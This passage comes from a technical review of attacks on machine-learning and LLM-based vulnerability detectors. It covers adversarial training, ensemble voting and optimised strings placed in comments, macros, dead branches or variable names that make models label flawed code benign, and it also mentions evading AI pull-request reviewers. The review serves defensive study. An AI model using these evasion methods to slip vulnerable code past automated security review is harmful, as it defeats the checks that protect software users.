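This evidence is limited, however. Risse and Böhme used only one method of adversarial training, and they don't report how well the trained models withstood the attack used in training. If the training didn't protect the models even against that attack, there was no protection to carry over to other transformations. The published version of the study omits this experiment.

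### Telling a flaw from its patch

A model can be stable under rewriting because it responds to very little in the code. Risse and Böhme therefore also tested whether detectors' predictions change when a flaw is fixed. Their dataset, VulnPatchPairs, contains about 13,100 functions labeled vulnerable in Devign, each paired with its patched version from the FFmpeg or QEMU repository. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a detector that makes the same prediction for both versions of every function also scores 0.5.

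The three models in the preprint scored 0.503, 0.524 and 0.527, an average of 0.518. Risse and Böhme then tested 33 models trained on rewritten code, one for each combination of model and transformation, and these averaged 0.517. Augmentation had restored accuracy on familiar rewrites but had not made the models better at recognising a repair. It was unlikely to do so, because every rewritten training function kept its original label and none of the training data showed a flaw next to its patch.

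The published version adds UniXcoder (0.414), GraphCodeBERT (0.342) and CodeBERT (0.294), which all scored far below 0.5 and bring the average down to 0.434. Risse and Böhme conclude that none of the six models can distinguish a flaw from its patch, but CodeBERT's score does not fit that conclusion, because reversing all its verdicts would give an accuracy of 0.706. Its recall and precision imply that it flagged about 59% of the vulnerable functions and nearly all of the patched ones, although the two versions of a function share most of their text.

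The study does not explain the reversal. One possible cause is a difference in formatting, because Risse and Böhme extracted the patched functions from the repositories, while the vulnerable ones came from Devign. If so, models trained on the pairs should have learned to recognise the formatting and scored close to 1, but the best reached only 0.616. Until someone explains the reversal, the three scores close to 0.5 are better evidence than the average of 0.434.

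Training models to separate flawed code from its patched version raised their average accuracy on VulnPatchPairs to 0.598. On Devign's ordinary test set, however, these models scored 0.559, compared with 0.657 for models trained on Devign.

Wrong labels limit the score a detector can get on VulnPatchPairs. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable in Devign and found a flaw in 68, no flaw in 23, and could not decide on 9. A later audit by Risse, Liu and Böhme, *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2025), found a flaw in only 47 of 100. If a function labelled vulnerable has no flaw, a perfect detector calls both it and its patched version safe, and the test counts one of those verdicts as wrong. A perfect detector would therefore score about 0.84 if 68% of the labels are right, and about 0.74 if 47% are. Given those limits, 0.598 is better than it looks, but 0.518 is still close to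 guessing.

### ZigZag on held-out transformations

Li and colleagues got a much better result with ZigZag. They trained detectors on rewrites from three of their eight transformations and tested them on all eight. The table shows average F1 scores separately for the three transformations used in training and the five held out.

| Detector | Before hardening, held-out | After hardening, familiar | After hardening, held-out |
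|---|---|---|---|
| SySeVR (slices, recurrent network) | 28.4% | 82.5% | 79.5% |
| Functions, convolutional network | 40.2% | 67.7% | 66.6% |
| Functions, recurrent network | 43.6% | 75.1% | 73.3% |
| Functions, recurrent network on syntax tree | 44.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% |

SySeVR had the largest gap between familiar and held-out transformations. ZigZag reduced its false-negative rate on held-out transformations from 75% to 21%, 3 points above the 18% on familiar ones. By Risse and Böhme's measure, ZigZag restored about 86% of the F1 that SySeVR had lost to held-out transformations and about 90% of what it had lost to familiar ones.

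Li and colleagues also trained SySeVR on each of four subsets of the eight transformations, with three to six transformations per subset. F1 averaged 0.7 points lower than with training on all eight. The choice of transformations made little difference as long as the defender knew about at least three.

The gap was wider on real software. The original SySeVR had missed 73 rewritten forms of the 19 real flaws. The hardened detector caught 17 of the 20 made with familiar transformations (85%) and 37 of the 53 made with held-out ones (70%). With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

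### Why the results differ

ZigZag's training method can't be the whole explanation, because some protection must have carried over to the held-out sets without it. Li and colleagues also retrained SySeVR in the plain way on the same three transformations, which lowered its overall false-negative rate to about 32%. The test programs fall into nine groups, the originals and eight rewritten sets. If these are of similar size, the five held-out sets make up five ninths of the total. If the plainly retrained detector had missed 75% of the flaws in those five sets, its overall rate would have been about 42%, even if it had caught every other flaw.

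The rewriting tool is a more likely cause. All eight transformations came from Tigress, which can make changes that have little to do with the transformation requested, such as the `while` loops and pointers it added when it split a function. If Tigress makes similar changes whichever transformation the user selects, a detector trained on three transformations also learns to handle much of what the five held-out ones do.

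Two further results fit this explanation. Each of the eight transformations made the original SySeVR miss between 66% and 79% of the flaws, a narrow range for edits that are supposed to be of different kinds. Training on more of them added almost nothing, as expected if a few examples are enough for a model to learn the patterns the tool leaves in code. The transformations that Risse and Böhme used appear to share much less. For example, renaming a function leaves its body unchanged, so a model learns nothing about inserted comments from it.

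Passing the programs through Tigress without requesting any particular transformation would test this explanation. If the ordinary detectors already failed on that output, the tool's side effects would account for much of the success of both the attack and the defence. The study by Li and colleagues includes no such control, so the explanation remains conjecture.

The number of transformations in the training set may also matter. Li and colleagues trained on three at once, while the main experiment of Risse and Böhme used one at a time. A model trained on only one edit can learn it as a special case, while a model trained on several is more likely to rely on what they leave unchanged. The partial recovery with mixed training supports this, as does the Strike experiment, in which detectors trained on a mixture of renaming and structural changes also resisted rewrites from other attacks. But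 mixed training fell short of training on the test transformation, so variety alone probably doesn't explain a gap as small as 3 points.

Li and colleagues also kept the original programs in the training set. Risse and Böhme replaced them, which could account for some of the extra loss in their experiment but does not explain why their models gained no protection.

The studies also used different detectors. Li and colleagues used older recurrent and convolutional networks, and rewriting lowered SySeVR's F1 by about 60 points. The transformers lost only a few points on average. A 60-point drop may have one main cause that training can remove, while a drop of two or three points may come from many weaknesses that each need a separate fix. Neither study tested both kinds of detector on the same rewrites.

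Differences in the data explain less, because the VulDeePecker dataset comes from the NVD and SARD, the same two collections that Li and colleagues used. Four of the six transformers still did worse on this dataset after training on a different transformation.

Neither study separates these causes. The most useful next test would train a detector on the output of one tool and attack it with another tool or with manual edits. Without such a test, ZigZag's result is evidence of protection against other Tigress transformations, but not against other tools an attacker could use.

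Cleaning the code before the detector reads it avoids part of the problem. Risse and Böhme acknowledge that preprocessing could neutralise several of their transformations, for example by mapping all names to standard ones. Deleting comments would likewise defeat any edit made only of comments, including the pasted training code. That was one of the three most damaging transformations, lowering accuracy on Devign by between 2.1 and 11.5 points, depending on the model. The other two were reordering the parameters and adding a call to a new function, and undoing them would require analysing the program as well as its text.

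### Flaws that a single function cannot show

A more basic objection is that a function's text often does not determine whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues reviewed 81 papers on learned vulnerability detection from leading conferences and journals between 2020 and 2024. In 71 of them, the task was to decide whether a single function contained a flaw. Risse and colleagues also audited 300 functions labelled vulnerable and confirmed a flaw in 151. In all 151 cases, identifying the flaw with certainty required information from outside the function.

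In one example from TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library, a function divides by an argument called `num_splits` and crashes if it is zero, but every caller might check for that first. In 64 of the 151 cases, the verdict similarly depended on the function's arguments. In another 73, it depended on what another function does, such as whether a search routine can return a result that is too long. The remaining cases depended mostly on global variables. Risse and colleagues also argue that many functions labelled harmless would be vulnerable if another part of the program called them differently.

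By this standard, the flaw in `sum_header` also depends on context, since the function never overflows if every caller passes at most 16 bytes. Most programmers would still want a warning about the missing check. The 151 cases show that the labels depend on the whole program, so a detector given only one function has to guess part of what determines them. Its estimate that a function is probably dangerous can still be useful, so the cases do not show that function-level detection is impossible.

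Detectors may base that guess on clues that have little to do with the flaw. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only how often each word occurs in a function, and it scored about as well as the best published detectors on these datasets. Word counts don't record whether a length check comes before or after a copy. The classifier's scores show that a model can do well on these datasets without understanding the code, though they don't prove that larger models use the same clues.

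Missing context could also help explain why protection against one kind of rewriting fails to carry over to others. If a function's text does not determine its label, a model can reduce its training loss further only by using features that happen to correlate with the label, such as a project's vocabulary or style. Training on one transformation makes the features it changes less useful, but the model can switch to features that a different transformation changes. This would produce the pattern that Risse and Böhme found, but they did not test the explanation. Repeating their experiment with detectors that also read the function's callers and callees could help test it.

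Missing context does not fully explain the poor scores on VulnPatchPairs. When a patch adds a missing check inside the function, both the flaw and its repair are visible in the function's code. A detector may be unable to determine whether the original was exploitable, but it should still give the patched version a lower vulnerability score.

A hostile author can also exploit missing context to evade any detector that reads functions one at a time. The author can leave `sum_header` unchanged and omit the length check from the function that calls it. The text of `sum_header` is the same whether or not the caller checks the length, so the detector must give it the same score in both cases, however many rewritten versions it has trained on.

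## Experiments with several detectors or several versions of the code

A retrained detector is still fooled by some rewrites, and an attacker needs to find only one. An ensemble aims to reduce this risk by combining several predictions. One design runs several models on the same function and takes a vote, which helps if the models have different weaknesses. The other runs a single model on several randomly rewritten copies of the function and takes a vote over its predictions, which helps if the attacker's edit is fragile enough for further random edits to spoil its effect.

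### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three detectors flag the same set of flaws. A rewrite evades each of them 40% of the time, each also flags 10% of harmless code, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote misses a rewritten flaw if at least two of the three miss it:

```
3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352
```

The same calculation with 0.1 in place of 0.4 gives the false-positive rate, 0.028. Other voting rules trade one error for the other:

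| Rule | Evasion rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 40% | 10% |
| Flag if at least two detectors flag | 35.2% | 2.8% |
| Flag if any detector flags | 6.4% | 27.1% |
| Flag only if all three flag | 78.4% | 0.1% |

Majority voting removes most of the false alarms but few of the evasions, because voting helps little when each detector is wrong almost half the time. With three detectors that err independently, a vote would cut an attack success rate of 10% per detector to 2.8%, but would raise a rate of 60% to 64.8%.

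Flagging code when any one detector raises an alarm looks much safer, but it also flags 27% of harmless code, and a single detector with a threshold low enough to flag that much would also miss fewer rewritten flaws. With a majority vote, the thresholds could be lowered until each detector flagged about 20% of harmless code, and the vote would still flag only 10%. As with hardened detectors, a fair comparison needs equal false-positive rates.

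### Why detectors make the same mistakes

Detectors trained on the same functions also learn from the same wrong labels and can pick up the same shortcuts. If a project's vocabulary predicts the label in the shared training set, all three models may rely on it, and a rewrite that changes the vocabulary can cause all three to make errors at once. ZigZag's two classifiers share even more, because both use the same feature generator and neither can use information that the generator discards.

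*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems that check code written by other AI systems. A checker that has learned the same distribution as the code it protects will tend to miss the cases that the builder missed. The paper derives this from a theoretical model, so it gives a reason to doubt that the builder's and checker's mistakes are independent, but it doesn't measure how often they coincide.

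Mistakes also coincide if some flaws are easier to hide. Suppose a rewrite evades each detector 70% of the time for half the flaws and 10% of the time for the other half. Each detector's overall evasion rate is still 40%, but 17.2% of the flaws evade all three detectors, instead of 6.4%. The majority vote misses 40.6%, slightly more than one detector alone. If the detectors always missed the same flaws, every voting rule would have an evasion rate of 40%.

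### A vote of three graph networks

Rath and colleagues also tested a majority vote of Devign, ReVeal and ReGVD, the three graph networks they had attacked individually, on 13,870 functions rewritten by NatGVD. Each function had fooled at least one of the three. The vote missed 16.88% of them. They compare this with the single detectors' evasion rates of 33.33% for Devign, 53.04% for ReVeal and 36.02% for ReGVD.

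If the three detectors were independent, a majority vote would have an evasion rate of about 36% at those rates. The published figure, 16.88%, is less than half that. This would be surprising for three networks with the same training data, but the rates probably have different denominators. The single-detector rates are the share of functions with at least one version that evades the detector, while the 16.88% appears to be a share of versions. A version also has to fool two detectors to evade the vote. If one version of a function fools only Devign and another fools only ReVeal, the function counts against both detectors, but neither version evades the vote.

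A fairer comparison uses only the 13,870 versions. At least one detector missed each of them, and two or three detectors missed 16.88%, so the detectors missed between 39% and 45% of these versions on average. The vote therefore let through about two fifths as many as a typical detector did, which is a real improvement against a fixed set of rewrites.

About 2,340 versions got past the vote, but Rath and colleagues don't report how many functions those versions came from, so the number of flaws an attacker could hide is unknown. This attack could hide most of the flaws if the versions are spread across many functions, but only a few if they come from a few functions.

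The result also doesn't show whether the detectors' mistakes were independent. If each detector missed 16% of all the versions NatGVD generated, including those that fooled none of the three, independent mistakes would produce almost exactly the published 16.88%. If each missed only 5%, independent mistakes would produce about 5%, and 16.88% would mean that the detectors share many mistakes.

The vote was also worse than ReGVD alone on harmless code. False positives rose by 55.9% and precision fell by 6.6%, although majority voting is supposed to reduce false positives. Shared mistakes can't fully explain the rise, because the vote produces a false positive only when at least two of the three detectors do. If all three had equally many false positives, the vote could have at most 1.5 times as many as each detector alone. At least one of the other two networks must therefore produce more false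 positives than ReGVD.

The vote probably also flagged more of the vulnerable code. If ReGVD's precision was around 60%, the extra false alarms alone would have lowered precision to 49%, a bigger drop than Rath and colleagues report. Part of any advantage the vote has over ReGVD may therefore come simply from flagging more code. Rath and colleagues warn that the extra false alarms could make the ensemble unacceptable in practice.

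### One model and several copies

Voting over copies of the code has worked well in one experiment and poorly in another. In the successful experiment, ENBECOME voted over copies with edited identifiers, which stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had worked before. Han and colleagues explain that an attack depends on carefully chosen names, so random edits easily destroy its effect. When they made 100 such copies of an attacked function, the model usually classified most of them correctly.

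Sun and colleagues used five copies of the code, with at most two identifiers renamed in each. They tested the vote across these copies against variable names they had optimised using the target model's weights. The targets were three language models, one of which, CodeAstra, was built to find vulnerabilities.

| Evasion rate | One verdict | Vote over five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.6% |
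| CodeAstra | 85.4% | 82.7% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 16.3% | 14.6% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that small random changes don't disturb the optimised names enough to restore the correct verdict. But most of the copies probably still contained the attacker's name, and a vote can't undo an edit that appears in most of the copies. In a function with ten identifiers, renaming two at random removes the attacker's name from a copy 20% of the time, and from at least three of five copies only about 6% of the time. ENBECOME picks 90% of the identifiers for editing, so an attacker's name rarely survives. The two experiments also used different models and attacks, which may explain part of the gap.

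Renaming more identifiers can make detection less accurate if the model relies on names to find flaws. The system also has to run the model once for each copy of a function, so checking 10,000 functions with ENBECOME's settings would take a million runs.

### Transformations that change the program

Both designs can use semantics-preserving rewrites other than renaming if the tools that make them are reliable. Hort et al. searched for rewriting tools and found 94 transformations in 28 publications. Code was available for 19 of the publications. Four of those 19 offered several transformations that work on C or C++, which gave Hort et al. 39 to implement and test.

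They applied each of the 39 transformations to functions from the Devign dataset, read up to 20 of the results, and rejected the transformation if they found any change in behaviour. They rejected 23, including all those from NatGen, a project that uses rewriting to pretrain code models. One faulty transformation moved the declaration of a loop counter `i` into the first of two loops, so the second loop used `i` where it was no longer declared. RoPGen's renaming tool did not handle the assembly code that some Devign functions contain.

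A single error was enough for rejection, so the 23 failures don't mean that 59% of rewritten programs are wrong. Some of the tools were also originally built for other purposes, such as disguising who wrote a program, and may work better on whole files than on isolated functions. Passing the check also doesn't prove that a transformation is safe, because one that breaks 5% of functions still has a 36% chance of producing 20 correct results in a row.

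These errors matter for robustness studies that reuse published tools, because a rewrite that repairs the flaw or breaks the program can count as a successful attack. In robust training, an accidental repair also leaves safe code labelled "vulnerable". Researchers therefore need to check a tool's output on their own dataset, even if an earlier paper describes the tool as semantics-preserving.

### Why the accuracy results are doubtful

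Hort et al. used the 16 remaining transformations to test ensembles of two code models, VulBERTa and PLBART. On average, they could apply about six of the transformations to a function. They combined verdicts by majority vote, by averaging the predicted probabilities, and by a weighted sum with weights fitted on separate validation data. No combination was more accurate than VulBERTa alone:

| Accuracy on Devign | VulBERTa | PLBART | Both models |
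|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, no ensemble | 64.7% | 61.8% | |
| Original code, best ensemble | | | 62.5% |
| Original and rewritten code, best ensemble | 52.5% | 59.2% | 60.6% |

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that voting over copies does serious harm. VulBERTa's best result is below the 54% that a detector would reach by labelling every function "not vulnerable". Hort et al. also report that rewriting changed 49% of the predictions, about as many as random guessing would change. This is hard to reconcile with Risse and Böhme's experiments, where similar edits to the same dataset lowered the accuracy of six models, including these two, by only about 2.5 points on average.

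The figures for the two models voting on the original code are also inconsistent. Two models can tie, and Hort et al. tried counting ties as "vulnerable" and as "not vulnerable". If the models agree, both rules return the shared verdict. If they disagree, exactly one model is right and exactly one rule is right. The two rules' accuracies must therefore have the same sum as the two models' accuracies, but the models' accuracies add up to 126.5 and the rules' to 113.4.

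Both problems could have arisen because the evaluation matched some predictions to the wrong functions, which would move accuracy towards that of guessing. The published numbers can't confirm this. Until someone repeats the experiment, its results are weak evidence against voting. Such an error wouldn't affect the finding about faulty transformations, since Hort et al. reached it by reading the rewritten code.

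Hort et al. did not attack their ensembles, and their accuracy figures, even if reliable, would not measure resistance to attack. ENBECOME, for example, made attacks harder without improving accuracy on ordinary code.

### Searching for a way past the vote

NatGVD generated its versions by fixed rules, without using the ensemble's verdicts to guide the search. Sun and colleagues report no attack re-optimised against their five-copy vote. An adaptive attacker would try to change the combined verdict. If three detectors decide by majority, the attacker needs to fool only the two weakest, however good the third is. If the vote is over renamed copies, the attacker can use edits that renaming doesn't affect, such as a dead branch, which appears in every copy.

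Repeated tries also favour the attacker, and how much they help depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose each rewritten version has a 10% chance of evading each of three independent detectors, and the attacker can test 160 versions, about as many as NatGVD generated per function when it attacked UniXcoder. If the versions succeed or fail independently, the attacker has a 99% chance of getting at least one past a majority vote, but only a 15% chance if a single alarm is enough to flag the code. Real versions of one function resemble each other, so both figures are probably too high.

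### Combining a model with static analysis

Detectors that work in different ways should share fewer weaknesses. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) tested a majority vote of three malware detectors: a neural network, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) and ssdeep, which looks for near-copies of known files. When the attack targeted the random forest, the vote still caught over 92% of the malicious programs and flagged fewer than 21% of the harmless ones, because the other two detectors outvoted it. An attack that fools two of the three would defeat the vote. The test used compiled programs, and the attack targeted one detector rather than the vote.

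For source code, a learned model can be combined with static analysis, which examines a program without running it. A rule that follows data from an input to an array gives the same result whatever the variables are called. But rule-based tools also miss some flaws and often raise many false alarms, as the scanner Checkmarx did in the tests by Li and colleagues. If Checkmarx's mistakes in those tests were independent of the hardened SySeVR's, flagging code when either tool flags it would reduce SySeVR's misses from 19.2% to 11% but raise its false-positive rate from 8.4% to 44%. Requiring both tools to agree would reduce the false-positive rate to 3% but miss 66% of the flaws.

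Static analysis can also prepare the model's input instead of supplying a vote. *LLMxCPG* (2025) uses a graph of the program's syntax, control flow and data flow to extract the lines relevant to a possible flaw, then gives that slice to a language model. Removing comments had no effect on its predictions because the slices never contain comments, but the other three rewrites in the test could still affect them. On PrimeVul, rewriting led the system to catch more flaws but also raise more false alarms (higher recall, lower precision). The rewrites were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show how well the slicing would withstand an attacker who tried to keep the important lines out of the slice.

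Sun and colleagues' attack does not cover systems that combine a language model with static or dynamic analysis. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) tested a reviewer that had to run static analysis and resolve confirmed warnings before approving a change. This reviewer caught 20 of 33 attacks that had got past an ordinary AI reviewer.

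## Attack tests on detectors built from large language models

*A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these models perform worse when variables are renamed or code is reordered or reformatted. This happens even though they have learned from far more code than smaller detectors, including many ways of writing the same thing, and can explain what a function does. The size of the drop depends heavily on how researchers choose the edits and count the failures. In one experiment, for 87% of the flaws that OpenAI's GPT-4o had flagged, at least one of five edits could hide the flaw. In another, GPT-4o's accuracy changed by only about 4%.

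### Five attacks on six models

The 87% figure comes from Sun and colleagues, who tested six models on 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions. They took 3,000 from PrimeVul and 1,000 each from Big-Vul and DiverseVul, and removed functions that appeared in more than one dataset. The models had to answer "vulnerable" or "benign" without giving reasons.

Of the five attacks, one renames a variable and four add text that never runs: a comment, an unused macro, a block that the C preprocessor discards before compilation, or a branch whose condition is always false. Each edit contains a string of characters that the attacker has optimised on ten vulnerable functions to push the model towards "benign". The attacker then puts the same string into all the other functions. Because the string is the same for thousands of different flaws, its success means that the verdict depends on text unrelated to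 the flaw.

Optimising the string inserted in a comment greatly increased evasion. Comments with an optimised string evaded Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open model from Alibaba, 91.5% of the time, while comments with random text of the same length evaded it 13.2% of the time. Random renaming evaded the models between 7% and 30% of the time. The macro and preprocessor attacks were not compared with random versions. The fixed wording around their strings also suggests that the code is safe, so part of their effect may come from that wording.

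The strings also worked under conditions different from those used to find them. When Sun and colleagues replaced the detailed prompt with a plain question about whether the code was vulnerable, two of the attacks still succeeded more than 97% of the time. Adding randomness to GPT-4o's answers barely changed the result.

### How complete resistance works

Complete resistance is the share of correctly flagged flaws that stay flagged under every attack. For these five attacks, the formula is:

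```
CR = |R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ R₃ ∩ R₄ ∩ R₅| / |T|
```

T is the set of vulnerable functions that the model flags in their original form. R₁ contains the functions in T that the model still flags after the first attack, R₂ contains those it still flags after the second, and so on. A function counts towards complete resistance only if it is in all five sets.

Complete resistance can only stay the same or fall as attacks are added, because each new attack can only remove functions from the set detected under every attack. If each attack independently hides 30% of the flagged flaws, one attack leaves 70% detected, two leave 49%, and five leave 17% (0.7⁵). The result is an upper limit on what a model can withstand, because an attacker may use an edit that was not tested.

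The attacks tended to succeed on the same functions, perhaps because the models were less sure of their original verdicts on them. Each attack made GPT-5-mini, a smaller and newer OpenAI model than GPT-4o, miss between 11% and 28% of the flaws it had originally flagged. If the attacks were independent, those rates would give a complete resistance (the share of flagged flaws still detected under every attack) of 34%, but the measured figure was 56%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 3%, compared with a measured 13%.

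The table shows each model's complete resistance and the share of vulnerable and harmless functions it flagged before any attack. "Transferred" edits contain strings optimised on a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, while "direct" edits contain strings optimised on the model under attack.

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged | Complete resistance, transferred edits | Complete resistance, direct edits |
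|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 70.0% | 5.0% | 0.12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 16.8% | 0.3% | 0.13% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 99.0% | not reported | 12.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 22.4% | 11.0% | 0.6% | renaming only |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.2% | 13.0% | weights not public |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 54.4% | 56.0% | weights not public |

CodeAstra's 0.12% means it kept flagging 4 of 3,454 functions. The worst case matters more than the average over attacks because an attacker would use the edit that works best. Against StarCoder2, four of the five transferred edits evaded detection at most 4% of the time, but the macro edit did so 87% of the time.

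### Models that flag harmless code

StarCoder2's 99% recall means little without its false-positive rate. Sun and colleagues tested the other five models on 500 harmless functions but reported no such results for StarCoder2, which needed this check most.

CodeAstra, which was built to find vulnerabilities, flagged 69.1% of the vulnerable functions and 70.0% of the harmless ones, so it did no better than chance at distinguishing them on this test. Its near-zero resistance to the attacks therefore shows how easily irrelevant text changes its output, rather than the loss of a real ability to find flaws.

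GPT-5-mini separated the two groups best, by 19 percentage points, but it flagged more than half of the harmless code. Flagging so much code makes any detector harder to evade, but that can't fully explain GPT-5-mini's resistance, because CodeAstra flagged even more harmless code and resisted almost none of the attacks.

Sun and colleagues also tested the attacks on harmless functions. Every function that a model had correctly judged "benign" kept that verdict after all the edits. They take this as evidence that the edits cause targeted misses instead of disturbing verdicts in general. But the edits push models towards "benign", so verdicts that were already "benign" were unlikely to change. Applying the edits to harmless functions that the models had wrongly flagged would be more informative. If those verdicts also changed to "benign", the edits would be suppressing alarms whether or not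 the code had a flaw.

### Edits optimised on another model

Transferring an edit from an open model to a commercial one takes one query per function, while attacks that search by querying the target can take thousands. The strings from Qwen2.5-Coder 14B also worked on models from other companies. Their success rates against GPT-4o ranged from 19% for dead branches to 72% for discarded preprocessor blocks.

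Transferred edits can greatly underestimate how vulnerable a model is. Sun and colleagues measured this for variable renaming on Qwen2.5-Coder 32B:

| Model used to optimise the new name | Evasion rate on Qwen2.5-Coder 32B |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B itself | 92.6% |

The same might be true of GPT-5-mini. Sun and colleagues tested whether it seemed resistant only because the substitute model was weak, by attacking it with names optimised on the 32-billion-parameter model. The evasion rate rose from 10.6% to 13.4%, and they conclude that a weak substitute was not the reason. However, they tested only one of the five attacks this way, and both substitutes belong to the same family. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat on GPT-5-mini the direct attack that raised Qwen's evasion rate from 27% to 93%. GPT-5-mini's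 56% and CodeAstra's 0.12% therefore measure resistance to attacks of very different strength. When both are attacked with transferred edits, the figures are 56% for GPT-5-mini and 5% for CodeAstra.

Optimising directly on the target did not always help. Against CodeAstra, it raised the success rate of renaming from 5% to 85% but lowered that of discarded preprocessor blocks from 43% to 17%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the search got stuck on a poor string. An attacker with access to the weights could try both versions, so the complete resistance of the three open models with direct results may be lower than the table shows.

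### How firm the figures are

Most of the figures come from a single search with one set of ten functions. Sun and colleagues repeated only the direct renaming attack, using three different sets. Its average success rate was 81% on CodeAstra, 31% on Llama and 18% on StarCoder2, with standard deviations of 7 to 11 points. For Llama, the single run in the main results gives 43%. Variation of this size hardly matters for models with complete resistance close to zero, but it could noticeably change GPT-5-mini's complete resistance of 56%.

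Label errors could explain some of the evasions of GPT-5-mini, but not CodeAstra's result, because the edits reversed all but four of its verdicts, including those on correctly labeled functions.

The paper's title describes the edits only as preserving syntax and compilation, and renaming is the edit most likely to change the code's behaviour. The paper describes renaming a variable only within its scope, but the published template replaces the name wherever those characters occur, which could alter a quoted message or a longer name that contains them. Most of the models also have very low resistance to the attacks that don't involve renaming.

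The strings are also often conspicuous. A style checker or human reviewer might flag a variable with a meaningless name, so the results apply to an automatic gate that uses neither.

### Why another test found much smaller effects

Wu and colleagues tested six large language models on Big-Vul functions, using 100 vulnerable and 100 harmless functions in each of C and C++ as a base set. They applied six edits from earlier work, such as giving a function a misleading name or adding a cleaning step that does not fix the flaw. They measured how far each model's accuracy changed relative to its starting value and averaged the changes:

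| Model | Average relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.4% |
| UniXcoder | −6.1% |
| o3 | −13.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | −14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −14.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | −18.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −19.1% |

The table includes UniXcoder, the small transformer, for comparison. It was more robust than five of the six large models, and it also stayed stable in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*. Neither test supports the idea that size alone makes a detector robust.

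GPT-4o's 4.4% is far below the 87% that Sun and colleagues measured, partly because Wu and colleagues used a weaker attack, consisting of fixed edits not optimised against a model. Fixed edits were also much weaker in the other experiment, where random renaming evaded the models at most 30% of the time.

The two studies also use different measures. One reports the average drop in the number of flaws flagged, and the other reports complete resistance, the share of originally flagged flaws that stay flagged under every edit. Suppose a detector flags 60 of 100 flaws, and each of five edits, applied separately, hides 10 of those 60 but reveals 8 of the 40 that the detector had missed. The detector then flags 58 flaws after any one edit, a drop of about 3%. If each edit hides a different 10, an attacker who picks the right edit for each flaw can hide 50 of the 60, so complete resistance is only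 about 17%.

Including harmless code in the tests can hide even more of the damage to detection, because an edit that pushes a model towards "not vulnerable" raises its accuracy on harmless code. Some of the edits were also meant to cause false alarms, which would not help an attacker hide a flaw. The study's description of two of the renaming tests does not match its sample counts, so it is unclear which one used vulnerable functions. For these reasons, the averages can't be converted into evasion rates.

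GPT-4o's lead may partly come from averaging relative changes in accuracy. Across the four edits that the study tested in both languages, its accuracy fell by an average of 6.3% in C but rose by an average of 6.7% in C++. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise largely to GPT-4o's low accuracy on one test before the attack. When accuracy starts low, a small improvement is a large relative gain. For example, going from 10% to 15% correct counts as a 50% gain, which can offset substantial losses on other tests. On the same four edits, Gemini's accuracy fell by about 30% in both languages.

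The large models also performed poorly on unmodified code, with F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.66. A detector that flagged everything would score 0.67 on a balanced test. UniXcoder scored about 0.85, but it had been trained on Big-Vul, while the large models received only instructions.

### Verdicts that change in both directions

Larger experiments confirm that many verdicts can change even when the totals stay stable. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 565 vulnerable files in C, C++, Python and Solidity, a language for contracts that run on a blockchain. It covered 19 obfuscation techniques, which make code harder to understand without changing what it does and range from deleting comments to rebuilding the program's flow. A detection counted only if the model named the right type of vulnerability.

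The total number of detections stayed about the same under most obfuscation techniques, but models missed some flaws they had found before and found others they had missed. DeepSeek-R1, for example, detected 29% of the flaws in the C files before obfuscation and between 16% and 35% under eleven of the twelve groups of techniques. It did best when comments were removed, perhaps because they had interfered with detection.

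Virtualisation, which replaces part of a program with instructions for a small custom interpreter, had the strongest effect. It cut DeepSeek-R1's detection rate on the C files to 5%, and its attack success rate across models reached about 80% on C and C++ code. Mixing in a second programming language was next, with a success rate of about 75%. GPT-4o produced these rewrites, which change far more of the code than editing a comment or a name does, and it may have removed some of the flaws.

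Li and colleagues found that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters were notably unstable. Larger models held up better, but the gains shrank as size increased further. Models that reason step by step before answering did better on the original code, but their performance dropped more under obfuscation. If the comparison uses raw counts, part of that larger drop could be because these models found more flaws to begin with.

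It is still unclear whether reasoning helps a model resist attacks. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers, resisted far better than GPT-4o, which had to give its verdict immediately. But o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reason, and both lost more accuracy than GPT-4o in the test by Wu and colleagues, where the prompt asked every model to analyse the code in steps. None of the experiments covered here compared the same model with and without reasoning against optimised edits.

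Coding agents, which can use tools and read other files, have the same weakness. GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, both running versions of GPT-5, found more flaws than the models alone, but obfuscation still hid some flaws and revealed others. The agents in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* also did worse on rewritten code, even though the rewriting was milder.

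GPT-5-mini, the newest model that Sun and colleagues tested, dates from August 2025. Several generations of models had followed it by October 2026, and its score is little evidence of how well they resist attacks. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini suggests that newer models can do better, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

### Fine-tuning on successful attacks

Training on rewritten code helped smaller detectors, at least against rewrites like those in the training set. Sun and colleagues tried a similar defence on Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on vulnerable functions, copies of those functions with all five attack edits applied, and 500 harmless functions. The strings in the edited copies had been optimised against Llama itself, so this was adversarial training, but with only one round of attacks.

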